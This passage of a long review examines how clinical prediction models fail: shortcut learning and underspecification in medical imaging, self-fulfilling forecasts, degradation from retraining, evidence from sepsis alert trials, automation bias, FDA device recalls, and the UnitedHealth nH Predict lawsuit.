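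For a minimal example, let x be 1 if the lungs show a shadow and m be 1 if the picture has a certain marker. In the training hospital the two always agree. Consider the score

w × x + (1 − w) × m.

Every value of w gives the same predictions at that hospital, so the models score the same on any test that uses its patients. At a hospital that puts the marker on everyone's X-ray, the model with w = 1 still works, but the model with w = 0 flags every patient. The random weights that training starts from may determine which model the developer gets.

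This suggests a way to distinguish underspecification from a shortcut that improves a model's score. If a model needs the cue to get the best score, models trained in the same way should all share the defect. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around moles they already suspected. The ink reflected knowledge that wasn't in the rest of the picture, so the highest-scoring model had to use it. If the problem is underspecification, identically trained models should perform differently from one another when a stress test changes the conditions.

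D'Amour and colleagues found this in three medical systems, using copies that they trained for the experiment.

- For diabetic eye disease, they trained ten models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last stage of training. On images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, the models' AUROCs varied more than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712, but the difference was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on four familiar cameras and clearly different calibration on the fifth.
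- For skin conditions, ten models varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Only the variation for type IV, a darker shade, looked systematic (p = 0.03, 798 images). The researchers examined four skin types and call the result exploratory, so it is the weakest of the three.
- For kidney injury, they trained 15 versions of DeepMind's model on the veterans' records, using three network designs and five random starts for each. On a precision-recall measure adjusted for how common kidney injury was, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6.

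The kidney experiment is the most informative because the researchers changed specific cues. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, which staff usually measure in the morning along with many other tests. When they are worried about a patient, they often measure it at other times with a smaller set of tests. The hour and the accompanying tests therefore indicate that staff are worried, as a lactate order does in sepsis. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed the tests outside the smaller set. Performance fell, and the gap between the best and worst versions of the model widened. When two versions differed only in their random seed, the changes in their decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times.

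The cue was also unnecessary, since in a preliminary test a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data. A developer could remove this shortcut without lowering the test score, whereas removing the hospital cue from Zech and colleagues' unbalanced data would have lowered it. Neither edit to the kidney records altered only the misleading cue, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some medical information. But that can't explain why versions with almost equal scores responded so differently to the edits.

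A hospital can therefore rely on a stress test only for the copy of the model that was tested. If the manufacturer retrains the model on the same data, the new copy can have the same AUROC but different weaknesses.

### Shortcuts in newer imaging models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and adaptable to particular tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes PathoROB, a test of 20 such models on 99,392 pieces of microscope images from 34 medical centers. Despite their broader training, several models had internal representations that grouped images more by center than by type of tissue. When the researchers deliberately linked centers with labels, as Zech and colleagues had done with hospitals and pneumonia, models whose representations captured more of the technical differences between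 centers made more errors.

*RoentMod* (2025) examines another possible source of shortcuts, which is training one model to detect many findings. An enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs often occur together, so a model might raise its score for one when the other is present. That works on average but fails for a patient with only one of them. The researchers built a generator that edits a real chest X-ray to add or change a finding, then checked whether the scores for other findings also changed. Their results indicate that current multitask models may take such shortcuts.

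People can't always find these cues by looking at the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible cues, such as skin markings and chest drains, and traces of sex, age and race that aren't obvious to humans. To help find such cues, researchers often use saliency maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the colored area lies outside the chest, the prediction might be less trustworthy. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to help decide which parts of the images to edit. But a map that highlights the lungs doesn't show that the model used them correctly.

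### Does removing the shortcut help elsewhere?

The evidence that removing a misleading cue's influence works at new hospitals is encouraging but thin. Janizek, Erion and colleagues tried it for pneumonia in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020). The cue was the direction of the X-ray beam, which can signal illness because staff usually image bedridden patients from the front. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the cue from the first network's output, and the training penalizes the first network whenever the second succeeds. The resulting model did better on an outside hospital's images than a model trained in the usual way and models that used earlier methods of handling such cues.

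This method requires the developer to know which cue to remove. It also fails if the cue matches the label perfectly, as the source of the image did in the early COVID-19 datasets, because a model that ignores the source then can't separate infected from uninfected patients. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about popular methods that train models to ignore the source of their data. The only real remedy in that case is to collect images of both infected and uninfected patients from each hospital.

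*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that forcing a model to ignore a characteristic may suppress a real medical difference along with the shortcut. Age, for example, affects both how an X-ray looks and which diseases a patient is likely to have.

Another approach is to vary the training images so that no single scanner's style is a reliable cue. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, describes a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. At outside sites, the model scored 0.836 after ordinary training and 0.933 after training with added computer-generated images, close to its internal score of 0.95. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show which shortcut, if any, the model had used, because extra images can help a model in other ways too.

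### How common the problem is in practice

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had built to expose the problem, often with public datasets that made shortcuts unusually easy to learn. They show that a network can base its predictions on a marker in the image rather than on the lung, but not how many deployed products do so. Even in Zech and colleagues' study, models performed significantly worse at the outside hospital in only three of five comparisons.

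The same review suggests that large losses are far from universal. The AUROC of a model for distinguishing COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90 at outside sites. The AUROC of a commercial prostate cancer detector approved for sale in Europe fell from 0.95 to 0.91. But the review covers only six studies, and developers may be more willing to publish a successful transfer than a failed one. A model could also keep a steady AUROC by relying on a cue that both hospitals share, such as a chest drain. To estimate how common shortcuts are, researchers would need to run editing experiments on a representative sample of the products hospitals use, but DeGrave noted that there is no complete record of where hospitals installed the COVID-19 detectors.

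## Trials and field studies of what happens when staff act on predictions

A model can rank patients well without improving anyone's health. Staff have to see the score, believe it and do something they would not have done anyway, and that action has to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis and its alert flags 600 of them. Staff have already recognized 400 of those. They respond promptly to half of the other 200, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those 100, so the alert saves five lives. If staff responded promptly to every alert, it would save ten. If they still responded to only half, raising the sensitivity from 60% to 70% would add less than one life to the original five, assuming staff had already recognized the same share of the newly flagged patients.

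### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if it isn't caught in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients to screen and about 200 retinal specialists, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that can take up to ten weeks. Google built a neural network that could read the pictures while the patient was still in the clinic. Its developers put its accuracy at over 90%. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening program.

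For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. In its first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received as too poor in quality to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, and in a bright room the pupil shrinks, which makes the image dim. Nurses were frustrated that the system rejected some images that looked readable to them.

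The study's rules also required patients whose images the system couldn't grade to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. The network ran on remote computers, so clinics had to upload each image over the internet. At one clinic, a two-hour internet outage cut the number of people screened that day from about 200 to 100.

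The earlier accuracy study could not have revealed these problems, because all 25,326 of its images were gradable. The clinics' dim photographs were a form of distribution shift, and the system did not grade them, which is what engineers usually recommend. The problems came from how the referral rule treated patients whose images were not graded. The old arrangement also had weaknesses. Beede and colleagues report that nurses, who made the first assessment of every image, varied in their ability to do it, and a patient who waits ten weeks for a result may be hard to find again.

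A larger study in Thailand followed 7,651 patients from December 2018 to March 2020, with retina specialists checking every image as a safeguard. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for disease that threatens sight, so the network could work in ordinary clinics, at least when specialists check its results. Of the patients screened, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred, for ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as for disease. These results measure how well the system graded eyes, but they don't show how many of the referred patients reached a specialist or whether anyone kept their sight because of it.

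### Forecasts that alter what happens

When staff act on a prediction, the prediction affects the outcome they later record. This can make a harmful model look good or a useful one look bad.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer center that wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in dying patients because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

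To put invented numbers on this, take 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, 60 of whom survive six months either way. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Before the model, everyone got radiotherapy. The model gives only two different scores, and for such a model

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Here "sensitivity" is the share of survivors whom the model placed in the slow group, and "specificity" is the share of deaths it placed in the fast group. Before the change, both are 60 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.60. After the change, 20 more people die, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because 60 of the 80 survivors are in the slow group and 80 of the 120 deaths are in the fast group.

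By contrast, an alert that works can lower the model's AUROC. Suppose 100 ward patients have a 40% risk of deteriorating and 900 have a 5% risk, and a model separates the two groups correctly, for an AUROC of 0.70. If the alert then prompts nurses to visit the high-risk patients, and the visits cut their risk to 10%, 30 fewer patients deteriorate but the AUROC falls to 0.54. An analyst who saw only the 0.54 might advise the hospital to switch the alert off.

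An earlier version of the paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), shows that whether a change in AUROC is a good sign depends on which patients the hospital treated before it had the model.

| Whom staff treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
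| Those likely to have a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to have a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row and the ward alert in the first. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The table holds only if the model sorts patients into two groups, staff always follow it, the mix of patients stays the same, and the old policy was the same for everyone. Real hospitals break most of these conditions, so a manager couldn't safely use the table to decide whether a policy is harmful, but it does show that the AUROC alone isn't enough to decide this.

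Calibration gives more of a warning. In each group of patients,

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment.

For the fast-growing tumors this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20), or −0.20. The model still predicts 40% survival for them, but only 20% survive, so comparing predicted and actual rates would reveal the error. A model can therefore be well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it only if treatment stays the same or has no effect on outcomes for the patients whose treatment changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions.

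That claim is slightly too strong, even for the paper's own example. If the center had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumors, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects. A model can be useful by sparing patients a treatment that doesn't help them, and the theorem leaves out this benefit because it covers only the outcome the model predicts.

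The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If that expectation is wrong for some of them, researchers will not see it in the survival records, because few of those patients get the treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness in training data in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, noting that developers build most prediction models from records that include patients who had already received the treatment in question.

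The 2023 version also suggests that successful alerts might explain some disappointing AUROCs, and it mentions the Michigan validation of Epic's sepsis model. This is possible, but it can't explain why the AUROC in the later Michigan test dropped to chance when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors' orders. The analyses with and without those predictions used the same hospitalizations, so any sepsis the alert had prevented was missing from both.

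### Retraining on records the model has changed

In both examples, using the model causes a distribution shift, a change in P(Y | X). Hospitals normally respond to such a shift by retraining the model on recent patients. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effects of this retraining, using records of 130,000 patients from Mount Sinai in New York and from a Boston hospital.

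The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on the first to predict death after admission to intensive care, and simulated its use in the second. Whenever the model correctly predicted a death, the simulation gave staff a fixed chance of preventing it. If they did, the record changed from "died" to "survived". The researchers then retrained the model with the altered records and repeated the process. Throughout, they set the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

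At the lowest success rate tested, staff saved 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so 73% of the patients who would survive set off an alert, up from 56%. Performance then roughly leveled off. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Patients who had looked dangerously ill but lived because of the alert made similar patients appear less at risk in the new training data, much as asthma had seemed to protect people with pneumonia.

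The loss is surprisingly large for so few changed records, and the deaths prevented by the alert may not explain all of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients predicted to survive, so that 1% of those correctly predicted to survive died instead. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The alert would flag 90 of those 100, and staff would save four or five. At a specificity of 0.44, the model would correctly predict survival for 396 patients, and about four of them would die of neglect. Neglect would therefore alter nearly as many records as the rescues, and unexpected deaths among healthy-looking patients are particularly disruptive to a model's training. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the simulation measures the combined effect of successful alerts and neglect.

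A second simulation shows how using one model can degrade the data used to train another. A simulated hospital first used a model to prevent kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury, so preventing the injury might have prevented the death. When staff acted successfully on half of the correct kidney predictions, the records contained 185 fewer deaths. The new model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

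In a third simulation, two models ran at the same time, and treatment prompted by one made the other's latest prediction outdated. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input that marks patients whose care a prediction had influenced, and tried removing those patients from the training data. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored the specificity, and at high success rates they did little for the second model. Both also require the hospital to know which predictions staff acted on, which few records show. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking this. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, adds that the results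 are a reason to maintain models carefully, not to regard them as unreliable.

### Two sepsis alerts with fewer deaths

Some machine-learning sepsis alerts have done much better than the first version of Epic's. The best known is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University built from five years of records and which ran in five hospitals. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients with promptly confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter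 stays.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or missing ones, rather than hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that don't. A doctor may be slow to confirm an alert because the ward is overwhelmed, which may also harm the patient in other ways. Or the doctor may hesitate because the case is confusing, and confusing cases may be more dangerous than the records suggest. Statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary that contrasts TREWS with Epic's model, calls the study a trial, but nobody assigned the patients to groups.

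The second alert, COMPOSER, is a neural network from the University of California San Diego. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes an unusual check that COMPOSER runs before scoring a patient, to see whether the patient resembles those in its training data. If not, perhaps because of missing tests or an unfamiliar illness, it marks the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm. The same safeguard caused trouble in Thailand, but the consequences are milder in San Diego, where an indeterminate patient gets the usual care.

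Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared patients with sepsis before and after the university's two emergency departments switched on the alert. There were 5,065 patients in the 705 days before and 1,152 in the 145 days after. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the earlier period, allowing for seasons, trends and how ill the patients were, and used it to estimate what would have happened in the later period without the alert.

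| | Before the alert | Expected without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Died in the hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics in time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The headline result, 1.9 percentage points fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), is the gap between the last two columns. It corresponds to 22 lives in five months. But observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in 1,152 patients. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the effect, come from the statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. That estimate may be right, since the alert started in December and infections are usually worse in winter.

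Adding milder cases to the count can also lower the death rate without saving anyone. The study counted patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, and an alert that prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics will bring some milder cases into that group. The number of patients who met the definition rose from 7.2 a day before the alert to 7.9 a day after it, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. The increase may instead have come from more people falling ill that winter. The typical patient was no less sick than before, according to organ-dysfunction scores and lactate levels, which is evidence against an increase in milder cases but doesn't rule it out.

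The improvement in care is more convincing than the improvement in survival. It was larger relative to its uncertainty, it occurred at both hospitals, and an alert would be expected to affect care before survival. Mortality fell significantly only at the hospital that serves mostly poorer patients. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months and didn't examine the effect on people without sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

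### What randomized trials add

A before-and-after study mixes the effect of an alert with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Random assignment solves this, but randomizing alerts patient by patient is awkward, because a nurse who has learned to look for sepsis in one patient will look for it in the next. Researchers can randomize whole wards instead.

The SCREEN trial did this with 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. All the wards started without a visible alert, and five more switched it on every two months, in random order, until all had it. This stepped-wedge design let the researchers compare wards that had the alert with wards still waiting for it at the same date. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that the software also ran on the waiting wards but hid its alerts from staff.

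The alert used a simple score, the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. It notified the patient's nurse and doctor when the score reached two. According to NEJM Journal Watch, about 60,000 adults took part, staff received training in how to respond, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge and document each alert. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly lower in-hospital mortality over 90 days (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

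This is stronger evidence than either American study provides, though the effect is similar in size. The researchers counted deaths among all ward patients, so the alert could not improve the result by changing who counted as septic. The main weakness is that wards gained the alert as the pandemic went on, and the hospitals used some of them for COVID-19 patients, so the result relies on the analysis separating the alert's effect from other changes over time. The trial also can't show whether a learned model would have saved more people than three signs that any nurse can check, because it compared screening with no screening.

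Randomized evidence on learned sepsis models is more limited. Boussina and colleagues describe a trial of one such model in 142 patients, in which mortality was lower and stays were shorter with the model. If 15% of such patients normally die, a trial of that size would have about 21 deaths, and a few more in one group by chance could make a large apparent difference. Boussina and colleagues also mention a small randomized project at one hospital that used Epic's sepsis score. Patients whose staff saw the score spent more days alive and out of the hospital in the following four weeks.

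In a cluster-randomized trial at a Thai hospital, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department when a learned alert was used, compared with about 60% without it, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. By three hours the difference had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. Only three of the 11 studies of learned alerts in that review looked beyond accuracy, and the review reports better patient outcomes in two of them. The three were this trial, a cohort study of TREWS, and a before-and-after study of a deep learning alert. The randomized trial seems to be the one without a clear benefit to survival or recovery.

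Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether sepsis alerts reduce mortality. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of alerts of all kinds and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). But a pooled estimate is subject to the weaknesses of the studies in it, and HealthManagement's *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* describes the small randomized trials before SCREEN as mixed. The article also warns that screening may increase antibiotic use and therefore the spread of resistant infections. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, restricted their review to randomized studies because they regarded the effect on mortality as uncertain, although international guidelines strongly recommend that all hospitals screen for sepsis.

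Some researchers doubt that ordinary trials suit clinical prediction models. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, argues that a trial takes a year or more, by which time the developers may have updated the model or doctors may have changed the definition of the disease. This is a real difficulty for a model that changes every few months, but a poor reason not to run trials of the widely used ones. Many hospitals were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model nearly three years after its replacement came out, easily long enough for a trial like SCREEN.

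Randomization would also help with the retraining problem, because wards where the alert runs silently produce records that it hasn't influenced. A hospital that kept the alert silent in some randomly chosen wards while it was unsure of the benefit could both measure the alert's effect on patients and collect clean training data.

### Clinicians who see a wrong prediction

Hospitals often say that their models give advice and clinicians make the decisions. This arrangement protects patients only if clinicians can tell when the advice is wrong. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the risk of automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even though their own judgment would have been right.

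In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized online experiment with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they also saw predictions from either a reasonably accurate model or a deliberately biased one, such as a model that strongly tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

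On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, using predictions would make a hospital's clinicians less accurate overall if more than about one prediction in five were biased in this way.

Half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. But the explanations hardly helped. Clinicians who saw them were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate with a biased model than with no model, and the small improvement over biased models without explanations could have been due to chance.

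People answering an online survey may rely on the model more than they would at work, because they have no patient in front of them, can't order another test and know that nobody will be hurt. They also weren't tired or interrupted, which may have had the opposite effect. The result fits what happened with the cost-based algorithm, where doctors who could override the score corrected little of its racial gap. It also suggests that having a radiologist look at the output would not be enough to make shortcuts like those in the X-ray experiments harmless.

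Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the model. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. When most alerts are false, ignoring any one alert is sensible, but staff then leave correct alerts unread too.

### Why some alerts helped

The successful alerts might have had better objectives. Unlike the first version of Epic's model, TREWS and COMPOSER did not learn from billing codes, and the three signs in SCREEN involve no learned label. None of those signs depends on a doctor having ordered something, so the SCREEN alert couldn't simply repeat a suspicion that staff already had. These differences may matter a good deal, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the small randomized project with Epic's score also reported a benefit.

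Local fit is a weaker explanation. The universities that built TREWS and COMPOSER were familiar with the hospitals that used them, and probably met fewer surprises in the data. But the developers also ran the evaluations, so these hospitals had the developers' enthusiasm and attention as well as the software, and another hospital could buy only the software. The rule in SCREEN was not fitted to Saudi patients, yet it has the strongest evidence of the three.

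In all three, a specific person had to respond. In San Diego the alert went to nurses, because they open patients' records more often than doctors do. Each nurse received about 1.65 alerts per month, and only 5.9% of alerts were closed without a reason. More than half the time, the nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately. Those patients received antibiotics sooner, although the nurses had presumably also picked out the patients who looked worst. For TREWS, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. On clinicians' advice, the developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that staff would believe the alerts even though they came later.

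These response rates look far better than 13%, but the workflow depended on the model. Nurses can answer every alert when there are fewer than two a month, and a hospital can keep the number that low only if the model raises few false alarms. TREWS and Epic's model also differ in training data, target, setting and institutional support, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the workflow. Researchers could separate these effects by running one model on two randomly chosen sets of wards, with a named person required to respond on one set and an ordinary pop-up message on the other, but none of these studies did that.

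## Recalls, lawsuits, hospital surveys and the rules on checking models

Researchers at well-equipped hospitals found most of the failures described so far because they had the data and time to look. Most hospitals have never published a test of the models they run, so published studies can't show how common failures are. Recalls, lawsuits and hospital surveys provide some of the missing evidence, but each leaves out a great deal.

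### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3%) at least once. The study counts 182 recalls, but it counts a recall that covered several devices once for each device, so there were fewer than 182 separate problems.

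Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the others involved physical or biochemical hazards. Failures on patients unlike those in a model's training data would presumably count as diagnostic errors, but so would failures caused by programming bugs or faulty sensors, and the study doesn't separate them.

Of the recalls, 43% came in the first year after clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). The researchers' survival analysis found a similar pattern after allowing for the many recent AI devices, whose recalls could only have been early ones. In that analysis, about 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

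Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries reported none (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

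A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing validation and recalls. It counted 43 recalled devices among 903, using records up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this threefold difference disappeared after the analysis adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The statistical method shrinks uncertain effects toward zero, so it may understate the link. Still, the evidence that testing prevents recalls is weaker than the earlier figure of 2.8 suggests.

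Hardware was the strongest predictor of recall. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Two-thirds of the recalled products had a physical part that could fail, so recall rates are a poor measure of how often the models themselves fail.

Ren and colleagues also searched incident reports in an American database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. About half of the recalls therefore appear to have come without any public warning, though the search may have missed reports that used a different product name. Among the devices that had reports, the problem most often linked to a recall was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected.

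### Failures that never become recalls

Many of the models in the best-documented failures could not appear in these figures because US law does not treat them as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, such as analyzing past insurance claims to predict future use of care, deciding who is eligible for benefits, and managing population health. The cost-based algorithm closely fits this description. The law also excludes some software that advises doctors. Hospitals ran the first version of Epic's sepsis alert for years as a feature of their record system, without FDA clearance.

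Even for a regulated device, a recall usually starts when the manufacturer finds that the product doesn't do what it should. A model trained on the wrong label does what its manufacturer built it to do, so the company behind the cost algorithm could have checked its predictions against costs every month and found no defect. Distribution shift is somewhat more likely to lead to a recall because it produces visible errors, but a hospital has to notice and report them. If the hospital decides that the model doesn't suit its patients and switches it off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts in 2020, the failure may never appear in the national record.

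The public documents also give little information about which patients a device suits. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only four of those studies gave details of their design, one reported on men and women separately, and two reported on age groups.

### A predicted length of stay

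Lawsuits can expose a tool that no regulator reviews, but they begin with allegations. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest private Medicare insurer in the United States, over a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth had developed it for patients who leave the hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry.

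The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm calculated that his rehabilitation was complete, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used AI in place of medical professionals to deny elderly patients care it owed them. *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) names the same tool in a similar suit in Kentucky against Humana, another large insurer.

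The most specific claim about how staff used nH Predict is a report by the news site STAT, cited by Healthcare Finance News, that UnitedHealth set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Potter adds that the target was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide (InsuranceNewsNet, *Minnesota judge*), and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies nearly everything else, including all liability.

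If the plaintiffs are right, the main failure lies in how the insurer used the prediction. Suppose 100 patients have the same injury, age and medical history, and 25 need 14 days of care, 50 need 20 and 25 need 26. The best possible prediction for each is 20 days. The label is right, the patients resemble those in the training data and the model is perfectly calibrated, but if the insurer stops paying on day 20, a quarter of the patients lose six days of care that they need. If staff had to keep each patient's stay within 1% of the prediction, they would have less than five hours of leeway. A target for the average stay of all the patients a staff member handled would be much less harmful, because the 14-day and 26-day stays would cancel out and staff could meet the target without cutting anyone's care short.

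The tool may also have been trained on the wrong label. If it learned from how long past patients stayed, those stays would reflect what insurers had agreed to pay for as well as what patients needed. Using the prediction as a rule would also make it self-fulfilling, because the records would show stays ending on the predicted day. This is conjecture, and settling it would take an audit like that of the cost algorithm, comparing the predicted days with an independent measure of when patients were ready to go home.

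### The 90% figure

According to Healthcare Finance News, the complaint alleges that federal administrative law judges reversed about 90% of the denials they reviewed on appeal. Many reports of the case give this figure as nH Predict's error rate. Patients reach those judges only after losing earlier appeals, and Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed at all.

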